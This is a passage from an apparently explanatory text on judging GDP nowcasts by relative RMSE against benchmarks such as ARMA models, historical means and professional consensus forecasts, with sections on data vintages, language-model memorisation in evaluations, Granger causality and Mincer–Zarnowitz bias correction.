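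So if the economy were linear and its coefficients were stable and known, the ARMA forecast would be the best linear forecast from GDP's own past, and a more accurate linear nowcast would have to get its advantage from other series. Suppose a, r and s are all 0, b is 0.5, and u and v each have a variance of 1. Growth is then unrelated to its own past, so its ARMA model is only a constant, with an RMSE of √1.25, or about 1.12. A regression on last quarter's permits has an RMSE of 1. The relative RMSE is 0.89, and all of the gain comes from permits.

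For a system of 100 series with one lag each, the derived ARMA model can have 100 past values and 99 past errors, which is too many to estimate from 318 quarters of data. The short ARMA models that forecasters use are approximations.

### How the benchmark goes wrong

Every estimated coefficient adds some error. As a rule of thumb, a useless coefficient raises the expected MSE of a one-step forecast by about 1/n, so three useless lags estimated on 132 quarters raise it by about 2.3 percent and the RMSE by 1.1 percent.

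A short sample can also make noise look like a pattern. If growth had no relation to its own past and a forecaster tested 12 lags one by one at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 46 percent.

ARMA models have a further weakness when past growth matters little. With φ = 0.9 and θ = −0.9, the two terms cancel exactly, and the model gives the same forecasts as one with no terms. When data have little correlation over time, very different pairs of coefficients can therefore fit about equally well, and the estimates can swing widely when a few quarters are added. US growth may well be such a series. Németh and Hadházi examined its correlations, concluded that its past values could not describe it, and left them out of their models.

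The results in *The Big Macro Nowcasting Ranking*, which Karagiannakis maintains, fit this picture. The ranking divides each forecast's current-quarter RMSE by that of an AR(1). An autoregression has a ratio of 1.008 when BIC chooses its lags and 1.020 when cross-validation does, by testing each option on held-out parts of the past data. An AR(4) has a ratio of 1.049, although its three extra coefficients should raise the RMSE by only 1.1 percent. The rest may come from the pandemic, when four lags carried extreme growth rates into the forecasts for a whole year.

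A nowcast exactly as accurate as the AR(1) has a relative RMSE of 1 against the AR(1) and 0.95 against the AR(4).

### Simpler rules and a confusing name

Some forecasters avoid these problems by using a rule with few or no coefficients to estimate. If growth averages 0.7 percent a quarter but was −0.3 percent two quarters ago and −1.0 percent last quarter, the common rules give quite different forecasts.

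| Rule | Forecast for next quarter (percent) |
|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.70 |
| AR(1), weight of 0.3 on last quarter | 0.19 |
| AR(2), weights of 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.09 |
| No change in GDP | 0.00 |
| Repeat of last quarter's growth | −1.00 |

Economists use the name "random walk" for three of these benchmarks. In the Singapore study, it means repeating the last value. Marcellino, whose study of benchmarks appears below, uses it for a forecast of zero GDP growth. Karagiannakis uses it for an autoregression with no lags, in which the level of GDP drifts upwards at a constant average rate, so the "RW" in his ranking is a historical-mean forecast.

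The choice of benchmark can decide whether a nowcast looks good. If growth follows an AR(1) with a correlation of 0.3 from one quarter to the next, the RMSE of the best AR(1) forecast is 0.95 times that of the historical mean but only 0.81 times that of repeating last quarter's growth. Forecasting zero growth is also a weak benchmark. According to Németh and Hadházi, growth averaged 0.74 percent a quarter from 1960 to 2024 with a standard deviation of 1.07, so the RMSE of the mean over that period would be 0.82 times that of the zero forecast. A forecaster using only past growth could therefore report an improvement of almost 20 percent over either repeating last quarter's growth or forecasting zero.

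The historical mean still requires a choice of period. Average growth fell to 0.62 percent a quarter in 2012–19, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A forecaster who used the average of 0.74 for those years would have had an RMSE about 6 percent larger than one who used 0.62. A rolling average, which drops the oldest quarters as new ones arrive, adapts faster but is noisier.

### The rule for changing the denominator

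Readers can often replace one benchmark with another without rerunning any model. Let N be the nowcast, A the published benchmark and B the preferred one. Dividing both RMSEs by A's leaves their quotient unchanged:

RMSE(N) / RMSE(B) = [RMSE(N) / RMSE(A)] ÷ [RMSE(B) / RMSE(A)]

A nowcast's ratio to B is thus its ratio to A divided by B's ratio to A. The rule is exact when all three forecasts cover the same quarters and nowcast dates and use the same version of the actual growth rates. It does not hold exactly for averages of ratios. It also works for relative MSEs, provided both ratios are MSE ratios.

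Karagiannakis's ranking covers 219 month-end data sets from January 2003 to March 2021. The constant-growth forecast's RMSE for the current quarter is 0.839 times that of the AR(1). Dividing the other current-quarter ratios by 0.839 gives each model's RMSE relative to constant growth.

| Forecast of current-quarter growth | Ratio to AR(1) | Ratio to constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| Complete subset regression | 0.707 | 0.843 |
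| Bagged regression | 0.728 | 0.868 |
| Factor model with preselected predictors | 0.745 | 0.888 |
| Random forest | 0.804 | 0.958 |
| Constant growth | 0.839 | 1.000 |
| Sparse-group LASSO | 0.849 | 1.012 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.850 | 1.013 |
| LSTM network | 0.866 | 1.032 |
| AR(1) | 1.000 | 1.192 |
| AR(4) | 1.049 | 1.250 |

Complete subset regression averages the forecasts of many small regressions, each with a different set of predictors. Bagged regression averages regressions fitted to resampled versions of the data. The sparse-group LASSO can drop a whole predictor or just some of its lags. The ranking includes several versions of most methods, and the table shows one version of each.

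The sparse-group LASSO is 15 percent more accurate than the AR(1) but about 1 percent less accurate than a forecast of average growth. The average-growth forecast uses no outside data, yet its RMSE ratio to the AR(1), 0.839, would look respectable in a nowcasting paper. Of the ranking's 85 specifications, 80 use outside data, and all 80 are more accurate than the AR(1) for the current quarter. Only 56 of them are more accurate than the average-growth forecast, while one ties with it and 23 are less accurate.

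For the next quarter, constant growth has a ratio of 0.921 to the AR(1), and only 14 of the 80 are more accurate, the best by 1.6 percent. Karagiannakis concludes that machine learning methods produce more accurate nowcasts and one-quarter-ahead forecasts than the benchmarks. Against constant growth, the ranking strongly supports his claim about nowcasts but barely supports the one about the next quarter. He also notes that earlier studies found substantial gains over constant growth only for the current and previous quarters.

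The AR(1) probably did badly because of the pandemic. US GDP fell by about 9 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 7.5 percent in the third. After the fall, an AR(1) with a mean of 0.7 percent and a φ of 0.3 would have forecast −2.2 percent and missed by 9.7 points. A constant forecast of 0.7 percent would have missed by 6.8 points. An autoregression can also be less accurate than the historical mean in an ordinary expansion. At longer horizons, the AR(1) forecast converges to the mean, and the ratio of the two RMSEs rises to 0.999 three quarters ahead.

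Németh and Hadházi report two RMSE ratios for each of their neural networks, one against constant growth and one against a factor model. In 2012–19, a gated recurrent unit (a network with a memory, similar to an LSTM) had ratios of 0.589 against constant growth and 0.938 against the factor model. A convolutional network, which detects recurring patterns in the monthly data, had ratios of 0.627 and 0.999. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the factor model's own ratio to constant growth, which is 0.628 for both networks, as the rule requires. The factor model therefore achieved nearly all of the convolutional network's 37 percent reduction in RMSE relative to constant growth.

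When the period extends to mid-2024, the convolutional network's relative RMSE is 0.199 against the ARMA benchmark and 0.523 against the factor model. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the factor model a ratio of 0.38 against ARMA, so the network's error was about half that of a strong competitor.

The rule needs B's ratio to A, which some papers don't report. Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*, report accuracy gains of up to 40 percent from their changes to an existing Bayesian model. Those gains are relative to the original model, so the figure alone doesn't show how either version compares with an autoregression.

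### Many competitors instead of one

In the IMF working paper *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025) object that many studies compare a new method with only one model, such as a simple ARIMA (an ARMA model fitted to data that have been differenced to make them stationary). They compared seven econometric models and eleven machine learning algorithms with one another. They still divided every RMSE by that of one simple model, but this is consistent with their objection because, by the rule above, readers can compare any two methods that share a denominator.

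They first ran the models on simulated economies. In each one, hidden factors drove both GDP growth and 120 monthly indicators, and the models saw only the indicators. The simulated histories ranged from 40 to 200 quarters, and Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn generated 500 data sets for each length. The benchmark was an AR(1). In the version where GDP depended linearly on the hidden data, the average relative RMSEs included these:

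| Quarters of data | Three-pass regression filter | Elastic net | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.01 |

The three-pass regression filter builds a factor from the indicators according to how closely each one moves with GDP. The elastic net is a regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties. With 200 quarters, the random forest's error was about twice that of the elastic net, a simpler method, even though the forest was 22 percent more accurate than the AR(1), which would normally count as a success. When the simulated economy included strong nonlinear effects, the gains nearly vanished, and even the three-pass filter's ratio was between 0.87 and 0.96.

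The second part of the study covered China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam from 2018 to early 2024. The benchmark was an automatically selected ARIMA model. A factor model had the lowest error in two countries, and a bridge regression, which averages monthly indicators into quarterly ones and regresses GDP growth on them, had the lowest in another two. Penalised linear regressions had the lowest error in Türkiye and Mauritius. The paper's introduction lists India instead of Mauritius, but in its table of errors the factor model is the most accurate for India.

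The country results are less secure than the simulations. For the econometric models, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn chose predictors partly by judgement and partly by adding and removing variables until they reached the lowest RMSE. If that RMSE came from the test quarters, the procedure favoured the econometric models. For each machine learning method, they reported results from the better of two ways of converting monthly data to quarterly, which gave those methods a similar but smaller advantage.

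They also examined the pandemic years, 2020 to 2022, separately. In India, Mauritius and Vietnam, no model was more accurate than the automatic ARIMA. However, the published errors for the two periods are inconsistent. For India, the bridge regression's RMSE of 0.03 over the full period of about 25 quarters implies a total squared error of about 0.02, but its RMSE of 0.10 over the 12 pandemic quarters implies a total of 0.12. Part of the period can't contain more squared error than the whole, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. The two sets of figures must come from different calculations, so the pandemic results are weak evidence for or against the ARIMA benchmark.

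### Marcellino's case for a careful linear benchmark

Another response to weak benchmarks is to keep a model that uses only the target's own past but specify it better. Marcellino, in *A benchmark for models of growth and inflation*, asked whether a more sophisticated model of this kind should replace the simple autoregression. He forecast US GDP growth from 1980 to mid-2004 with 55 such models: 19 linear models, 21 whose coefficients could change over time, and 15 neural networks. He measured each model's MSE relative to that of an autoregression with four lags of GDP and a constant.

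| Forecast of GDP growth | Relative MSE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear model, one quarter ahead | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Best time-varying or nonlinear model, one quarter ahead | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Best linear model, two quarters ahead | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Best linear model, four quarters ahead | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The best linear model at all three horizons had four lags and a time trend, and the more complicated models did not improve on it. When Marcellino repeated the exercise with the data as they stood at each date, the complicated models did worse and the linear ones were consistently best. The published version, *A linear benchmark for forecasting GDP growth and inflation?* (2008), concludes that linear models "can hardly be beaten if they are carefully specified".

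Careful specification matters because a better autoregression can reverse a published finding. Ang, Piazzesi and Wei had reported that the yield curve, which compares interest rates on short-term and long-term bonds, was very useful for predicting GDP growth in 1990–2001. Their benchmark was an AR(1). Marcellino's model used a trend and four lags but no interest rates. For forecasts three years ahead, its MSE was 0.54 times that of the AR(1), which is a relative RMSE of 0.73. This was lower than for any model in Ang, Piazzesi and Wei's study.

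He found a similar problem in Stock and Watson's study of financial and economic predictors of growth. Adding a time trend to their autoregression for 1985–99 made it more accurate than their combined forecasts from those predictors. For inflation, models with many economic indicators could hardly improve on forecasts from an autoregression whose coefficients change over time.

Marcellino identified the trend model as the best by looking at the test period, so a forecaster in 1980 could not have known to choose it. When he estimated the models on rolling windows of 10 or 15 years instead of on all past data, the trend no longer helped. A benchmark picked because it did well in the test can be too strict, and an AR(4) chosen by habit can be too lenient. The fairest single benchmark is specified by a rule fixed in advance, such as the BIC applied only to past data. The historical mean is easy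 to report alongside it.

The best simple benchmark also depends on the state of the economy. In recessions, the most accurate of Marcellino's linear models was the forecast of no change in GDP, with a relative MSE of 0.38. This forecast did poorly in the rest of the period, so a forecaster could benefit from it only by knowing that a recession had begun.

### The professional consensus

The benchmarks so far use only past GDP. Professional forecasters also have monthly indicators, news and their own models, so their consensus forecast is usually a stricter test. In the United States, a common source is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia conducts each quarter. The consensus is usually the median response.

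With a consensus benchmark, a ratio below 1 instead means that the nowcast was more accurate than the typical expert, who had much of the same public data. If the consensus had a ratio of 0.75 to the AR(1) in Karagiannakis's test, for example, the bagged regression's ratio to the consensus would be 0.97 and the random forest's would be 1.07.

Németh and Hadházi cite one study with results against all three kinds of benchmark. Loermann and Maas (2019) used a neural network to nowcast US growth from 1999 to 2018. Its RMSE was 60 percent lower than that of constant growth and 17 percent lower than that of a factor model. The only reported result against the Survey of Professional Forecasters is that the network was at least as accurate. A factor model or a panel of experts could thus also achieve most of the network's gain over constant growth.

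A model that only matches the consensus can still be useful. The survey takes place once a quarter, while a model can produce a new nowcast whenever data arrive, and many countries have no comparable survey. By Mincer and Zarnowitz's cost argument, a cheap model that is as accurate as a panel of economists is worth having. However, panel members submit their forecasts around the middle of the quarter, so a nowcast made at the end of the quarter uses several more weeks of data, and a ratio below 1 may reflect only those extra data.

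## Matching what each forecast could have known

Timing matters as much with an ARMA benchmark. A nowcast and an ARMA forecast made on the same day may use GDP figures of different ages, or data that statistical agencies corrected only later. If a language model made the nowcast, it may even have memorised the outcome.

### One quarter, week by week

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York nowcasts US growth every week with a factor model. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, collected 21 weekly nowcasts for every quarter from the start of 2002 to mid-2020, beginning 20 weeks before BEA's first estimate. He compared them with forecasts from an AR(2), which he updated only when BEA published growth for another quarter.

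After BEA published first-quarter growth on 29 April 2009, the AR(2) had to forecast two quarters ahead to reach the third quarter, the first after the Great Recession. The New York Fed's nowcast of third-quarter growth was −1.76 percent on 29 May and rose in most of the following weeks. The AR(2) forecast changed only on 31 July, when BEA published second-quarter growth, and then stayed fixed for three months while the nowcast climbed to 5.1 percent by 30 October.

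As monthly data arrive, the nowcast's error tends to shrink from week to week, while the benchmark's error shrinks mainly when a new GDP figure comes out. The MSE of an AR(1) is (1 − ρ⁴)σ² two quarters ahead and (1 − ρ²)σ² one quarter ahead. If ρ is 0.4, a new figure that shortens the horizon from two quarters to one cuts the benchmark's RMSE by 7 percent.

The AR(2) in Siliverstovs's results improved by the same 7 percent. Its RMSE for 2002 to 2019 fell from 2.00 points 14 weeks before the GDP release to 1.86 points a week later. The nowcast's RMSE barely changed that week, so the relative RMSE rose from 0.90 to 0.98. After that, the benchmark's error stayed almost constant while the nowcast kept improving, so the ratio fell to 0.68 in the week of the release.

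An author who reports a single ratio can therefore pick a flattering date. The nowcast looks 10 percent better than the AR(2) at 14 weeks and 2 percent better at 13. The ratio is lowest in the release week, but by then the nowcast is of little use. An outdated benchmark also makes the nowcast look better. If Siliverstovs had kept using the two-quarter-ahead forecast to the end, the final ratio would have been 0.64.

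Timely data can improve nowcasts earlier in the quarter. Barlas, Guler Mert and colleagues (2021), in *Big Data Information and Nowcasting*, measured Turkish consumption and investment from payments by one bank's customers. These measures improved GDP nowcasts most at the start of the nowcasting process, when few official figures were available. A relative RMSE calculated at the end of the quarter would understate their value.

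### Data as they stood at the time

Agencies revise most economic series, so a fair test also needs the right data vintages. A real-time test gives each forecast the figures as they stood on its date. A pseudo-real-time test starts from today's figures and deletes the most recent ones to imitate publication delays. This method, which Hopp used, reproduces the ragged edge but not the errors in early data.

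The best evidence is a nowcast recorded at the time. According to Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, the Atlanta Fed has stored its model's real-time forecasts since August 2011. The New York Fed has published its nowcasts since 2016 and later reconstructed those for 2002–15 from old vintages. A reconstruction can use the data available at the time, but the model's designers already knew about the 2008 recession.

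In their 2007 working paper *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, Faust and Wright measured how much revised data change the results. Federal Reserve staff prepare a forecast called the Greenbook before each monetary policy meeting, and they archived the data behind it. Faust and Wright recovered 145 of these data sets, from March 1980 to December 2000, averaging 67 usable series each. They ran ten statistical methods, including an AR(4), on the data as they stood at each date, and then again using the December 2000 data for every date. Errors were smaller with the revised data in every case, but the methods' accuracy relative to one another and to the Greenbook was much the same. In this case a pseudo-real-time test would have distorted the RMSEs much more than their ratios.

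Vintages also affect how well a forecaster can estimate a model. In 1997, the available figures for 1980 had gone through years of revision, while the latest figures were initial estimates. A forecaster who estimated coefficients on that mixture would learn mostly how revised series relate to each other, then apply those relationships to unrevised data. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, recommend using each past quarter's predictors as they stood in that quarter, together with the first official estimate of growth.

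Their case for the first estimate assumes that nobody can predict later revisions. The variance of the regression's error is then

variance with revised growth = variance with first estimates + variance of the revisions

The revisions only add noise, so first estimates give more precise coefficients even when the goal is to forecast revised growth. Koenig and colleagues tested this on US growth from 1990 to 1997, using monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. Using first estimates produced smaller errors than the usual method and at least matched the Blue Chip consensus, a survey of professional forecasters. However they estimated it, the monthly model did better than an autoregression.

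The benchmark can have the same mismatch, since its predictors are past growth rates. Suppose true growth has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.4 from one quarter to the next, and first estimates contain measurement error with a variance of 1. An AR(1) that uses the true figure for last quarter has an MSE of 3.36. If it uses the first estimate instead, the MSE is 3.52 with the same weight of 0.4 and 3.49 with the best weight, 0.32. Using revised data would therefore make the benchmark's RMSE look about 2 percent too small, while using the wrong weight raises the RMSE by less than 1 percent. In this example, the vintage of last quarter's figure matters more than the vintages used to estimate the weight.

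### Which GDP figure counts as the truth

A forecast error also depends on which official figure the forecaster compares it with. Siliverstovs calculated errors against several releases. For the nowcasts made in the week of the first estimate, from 2002 to 2019, his figures give these results:

| Figure treated as the truth | Nowcast RMSE | AR(2) RMSE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA's first estimate | 1.28 | 1.88 | 0.68 |
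| BEA's third estimate, about two months later | 1.60 | 2.16 | 0.74 |
| Figures as of 30 September 2020 | 1.70 | 2.24 | 0.76 |

The same nowcasts cut the RMSE by 32 percent on one definition and 24 percent on another. If N and B are the two forecasts' MSEs against the first estimate, and V is the variance of revisions that neither can predict, then

relative MSE against revised data = (N + V) / (B + V)

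Adding the same amount to both MSEs moves the ratio towards 1. Revisions between the first estimate and the 2020 figures added similar amounts, 1.25 to the nowcast's MSE and 1.49 to the AR(2)'s.

Koenig and colleagues also found that early releases were easier to predict than late ones, although the choice of release did not change the ranking of their methods. They argue that forecasting early releases is a reasonable goal because these are most likely to influence households and firms. Faust and Wright used the figure on record two quarters later, because Fed staff try to forecast GDP as BEA defines it at the time and later revisions can change the definition. Either choice is defensible, but ratios from studies that use different releases are not directly comparable.

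### Jumping-off points

A good nowcast also helps in forecasting the quarters that follow. Fed staff reproduce much of BEA's method for building GDP, so they can estimate growth quite precisely before BEA publishes it. They can also allow for a strike or a hurricane, which an autoregression would treat as ordinary weakness. Faust and Wright asked how much of the accuracy of the staff's Greenbook forecasts came from this knowledge of the present.

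They added the Greenbook's estimate of the current quarter to the GDP history, as if BEA had published it, and ran the statistical methods on the extended history. They called its last quarter the "jumping-off point". Suppose average growth is 2.5 percent, the AR(1) weight is 0.4, and growth was 3.0 percent last quarter. The AR(1) forecasts 2.7 percent for this quarter and 2.58 percent for the next. If Fed staff expect a fall of 1.0 percent this quarter, an AR(1) that starts from their estimate forecasts only 1.1 percent for the next.

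For growth in the current quarter, the Greenbook was much more accurate than any of the statistical methods. Once these methods were given the Greenbook's estimate for that quarter, its lead disappeared for every later quarter and may even have reversed. None of the methods that used dozens of series clearly outperformed the AR(4). For inflation, by contrast, the Greenbook's errors were typically 10 to 40 percent smaller, and it generally kept its lead even when the other methods started from its own inflation forecasts for three quarters ahead.

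The finding affects how to read relative RMSEs for later quarters, though it doesn't make the Greenbook a worse nowcast. If a model has a relative RMSE of 0.85 for next quarter, the whole gain may come from its estimate of the current quarter. Running the autoregression from the model's own nowcast would show how much of the gain does.

The same test applies to early nowcasts. Fourteen weeks before a GDP release, BEA is about to publish the previous quarter's growth, and the New York Fed already has a nearly complete nowcast of it. Starting the AR(2) from that nowcast would probably remove much of its 10 percent disadvantage, which fell to 2 percent a week later, once the AR(2) could use BEA's figure.

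### When the answer may be in the training data

Using the correct data vintages is not enough to test a language model fairly, because its training text may include GDP growth for every past quarter. Supplying only the data available in October 2008 does not remove what the model learned about 2009. Recalling a single quarter can be enough to distort the ratio. In the eight invented quarters used earlier, the nowcast's relative RMSE was 0.80. If a model had recalled the slump exactly and made the same errors as the nowcast elsewhere, the total squared error would have been 7 instead of 16, and the ratio would have been 0.53.

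Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, cite evidence that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date works only partly. Their alternative, LiveMacroEval, scores nowcasts made before the official release. It covers 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices (CPI), payrolls, retail sales and home sales. Four 2025 language models with web search (OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3) made a nowcast of each indicator every hour, from the last week of the month in question until the release. The test ran for about six months and covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

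To show why the cut-off matters, Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 keep nowcasting for five days after three of the releases. Its nowcasts moved to the published value within a day. For unemployment in March 2026, they moved from a range of 4.40 to 4.45 percent to the official 4.30 percent.

The benchmarks for the agents were the Bloomberg consensus (the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists), nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and an automatically selected ARIMA model. The ARIMA model used only data published before the target month and never updated its forecast. Its forecast of March CPI therefore could not use February's figure, which comes out in mid-March, while the agents could search for news until the last hour. The ARIMA model is a much weaker benchmark than an ARMA model that receives each new figure.

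Zhao and colleagues decided against ranking the agents by mean squared error because the five indicators measured in thousands of jobs or homes account for more than 99.99 percent of the total squared error across all 16. Dividing each error by the indicator's typical size inflates the errors for producer prices, whose monthly changes are often close to zero. Producer prices then account for 42 percent of the total and CPI for 0.1 percent, and removing each model's largest error changes the order of the ranking. Equal weights also ignore how much each indicator matters to markets.

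These are good reasons not to add up errors across indicators, but they don't apply to a relative RMSE for a single indicator, where the units cancel. Zhao and colleagues also object that squared error evaluates a series of nowcasts at only one date. Their main score has the same limitation, since it uses only the last nowcast before each release. When they used the median nowcast from the previous day instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from −0.029 to −0.132, below the ARIMA model's.

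The score, called the LiveMacro Score, measures accuracy through stock prices. Using releases from 2010 to October 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated how far US stock futures move in the 35 minutes around a release when the figure differs from the consensus. They converted each nowcast's distance from the consensus into a predicted stock return, and compared it with the actual return. The consensus itself always predicts a return of zero. If M is the model's total squared error and C is the consensus's, then

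score = (C − M) / (C + M)

so the relative MSE is M/C = (1 − score) / (1 + score). Its square root is a relative RMSE against the consensus, and dividing by the ARIMA model's own ratio changes the benchmark.

| Forecaster | LiveMacro Score | Relative RMSE to consensus | Relative RMSE to ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
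| Automatic ARIMA | −0.118 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 matched the economists, and the smallest model did no better than the ARIMA. The agents did best on production and housing. CPI, retail sales and the price index for consumer spending accounted for 87 percent of the average agent's shortfall against the consensus. Stock prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release. Like GDP revisions, these movements add noise to every forecaster's error and pull the ratios towards 1.

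The ARIMA benchmark can be misleading, as a second run on releases from 9 July to 7 August 2026 shows. GPT-5's score fell to −0.118, which raised its relative RMSE against the consensus from 1.00 to 1.13. But the ARIMA model's score fell further, to −0.611, so GPT-5's RMSE relative to the ARIMA improved from 0.88 to 0.55.

The second run mainly tested different ways of setting up Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single agent scored −0.080, and an agent with a financial-analysis tool scored −0.055. A team in which one agent researched, another checked the figures and a third reconciled them scored +0.020, the only positive result. The team predicted much smaller departures from the consensus and more often got their direction right.

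Zhao and colleagues also simulated betting a dollar an hour on Polymarket, a prediction market, according to each nowcast. On GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, all four agents made money and three did better than the Atlanta Fed's model, though the New York Fed's nowcast did best. On CPI, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast returned 91.5 percent and the best agent 11.2 percent. On unemployment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first and the Chicago Fed's nowcast lost money. The GDP result depends on one official figure, although GPT-5 placed 1,423 GDP bets in March alone. The six-month test period, kept short to avoid memorised data, contained first estimates of GDP for only two quarters.

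The agents could also have copied published nowcasts from the web, but Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this. The agents' final nowcasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 standard deviations of a normal surprise, and the gap did not close as the release approached. GPT-5's large revisions did not cluster around the Federal Reserve banks' updates either. These tests would detect an agent that followed one published forecast closely, but could miss one that gave such forecasts some weight. The instructions told the agents to look up expert consensus, so part of their lead over the ARIMA model may come from other people's nowcasts.

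## Why greater accuracy and added information are different things

Even when a nowcast and its benchmark use data of the same age, the relative RMSE compares only their accuracy. A nowcast that is one percentage point too low every quarter can be less accurate than an ARMA forecast and still contain information that past GDP does not. Greater accuracy and added information are equivalent only in an ideal case, which economists have used to define causality.

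### The ideal case

Suppose a forecaster knows how GDP growth relates to its own past and to every other series, and makes the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. Adding a series cannot raise this forecaster's expected error, because a useless series would get zero weight. The relative RMSE against the best forecast from GDP growth's own past therefore cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the other series add nothing.

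Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, turned this comparison into a definition. One series causes another, in his sense, if the best forecast of the second has a smaller error variance when it uses all available information than when it leaves out the first. Nobody can list all available information, so he limited the definition to a chosen set of series and to linear forecasts. For a nowcast, the set is GDP growth and the monthly indicators.

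Economists call this Granger causality, and it is weaker than causality in the ordinary sense. For example, August's industrial production helps nowcast third-quarter GDP largely because factory output is part of GDP. Granger used a separate term, "instantaneous causality", when the current value of one series helps predict the current value of another. He suspected that much of it would disappear if statisticians recorded economic data more often.

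Whether a series adds information also depends on which other series are already in the information set. Granger gave the example of two series, Y and Z, that measure the same hidden series with independent errors, while the hidden series drives X one period later. Suppose the hidden series and all the errors have variance 1, and the hidden series is unrelated to its own past. A forecast of X from its own past has an MSE of 2. Adding Y lowers the MSE to 1.5, and adding Z as well lowers it to 1.33. The relative RMSE for Z is 0.87 if Z is added alone and 0.94 if Y is already included. Granger wrote that neither series would cause X once the set contained both, but this is too strong because each still lowers the error a little.

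The econometrician John Geweke later measured the strength of Granger causality by the logarithm of the ratio of the error variances. For a nowcast and its benchmark, this is

F = ln(benchmark MSE / nowcast MSE) = −2 ln(relative RMSE)

F is 0 when the relative RMSE is 1, 0.33 when it is 0.85, and 1.39 when it is 0.5. Successive gains add up on this scale. If employment data lower the ratio from 1 to 0.9 and trade data then lower it to 0.81, each adds 0.21 to F.

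In the ideal case F cannot be negative, so a ratio above 1 must come from chance or from a forecast that falls short of the ideal. Real forecasters have to estimate their coefficients, for example, and the combined errors in many coefficients can outweigh the information in the predictors. Ratios below 1 can also mislead. The constant-growth forecast in Karagiannakis's ranking had a ratio of 0.839 to the AR(1), which would mean an F of 0.35, even though the forecast uses no outside data.

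### Bias, scale and information

To separate a forecast's information from its correctable errors, Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted a regression of the actual values on the forecasts:

actual = α + β × forecast + residual

For a forecast that needs no correction, α is 0 and β is 1. In general, the forecast's MSE has three parts:

MSE = (average error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of the residual

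The average error is the forecast's bias. The middle term is the error caused by wrong scaling, as when a forecaster gets the direction of changes right but exaggerates their size. The residual variance is the MSE that remains after the best linear correction, and only this part depends on how much information the forecast contains.

Suppose growth, measured from its average, is the sum of a signal that monthly data reveal and unpredictable noise, each with a variance of 1. If growth is unrelated to its own past, the best ARMA forecast is a constant, with an MSE of 2.

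| Nowcast | Bias | Scaling | Residual | MSE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The signal plus one point | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Twice the signal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

All three nowcasts contain the same information, because subtracting a point from one or dividing another by two gives the third. Yet someone judging them by their relative RMSEs would conclude that two of them add no information.

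Mincer and Zarnowitz found real forecasts of this kind. They corrected both the business forecasts and the autoregressive extrapolations with regressions like the one above, then compared the MSEs again. For set E, which had lost to the extrapolation on both GNP and consumer spending, the results for 1953–63 were:

| Set E forecast | Relative MSE | Share of the forecast's MSE due to bias and scaling | Relative MSE after correction |
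|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 1.178 | 45% | 0.816 |
| Consumer spending | 2.855 | 88% | 0.375 |

The RMSE ratio fell from 1.09 to 0.90 for GNP and from 1.69 to 0.61 for consumer spending. The spending forecasts had been about 9 billion dollars too low on average, in a series that averaged 296 billion. Apart from this bias, they followed spending much better than the extrapolation did.

Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted the corrections in hindsight, using the same eleven years they were judging. A forecaster in 1953 did not know how large the bias would be, but it was persistent enough to notice. Across eight sets of forecasts, 43 of 64 predictions for years in which GNP rose were too low. Mincer and Zarnowitz argued that raising the forecasts by the average past error would help in future as long as the economy and the forecaster's method stayed much the same.

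They also related the corrected ratio to the information in each forecast. Call the actual values A, the forecast P and the extrapolation X. The partial r² of A and P given X is the share of the extrapolation's remaining squared error that the forecast can explain. The partial r² of A and X given P is the share of the forecast's remaining error that the extrapolation can explain. The error left after using both is the same whichever one comes first, which leads to

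corrected relative MSE = (1 − r² of A and P given X) / (1 − r² of A and X given P)

For set E's GNP forecasts, the partial values were 0.345 for the forecast and 0.180 for the extrapolation, which give a ratio of 0.80, close to the 0.816 calculated directly from the errors. For consumer spending, the values were 0.694 for the forecast and below 0.1 for the extrapolation, so the extrapolation added almost nothing to the forecast, even though the forecast's MSE was nearly three times as large.

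By this formula, a corrected ratio of 1 means only that the two partial r² values are equal. If both are 0.3, the forecast and the extrapolation are equally accurate, but combining them would give an MSE 30 percent lower than using either one alone. A forecast with a corrected ratio above 1 may also add information, though it doesn't always. Set E's forecasts of business spending on plant and equipment had a relative MSE of 2.48, which rose to 2.73 after correction. Their partial r² was 0.007, so they added almost no information to the extrapolation.

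Bias in the benchmark can also distort the ratio. Another set of forecasts, G, included predictions of the change in industrial production over one to four quarters.

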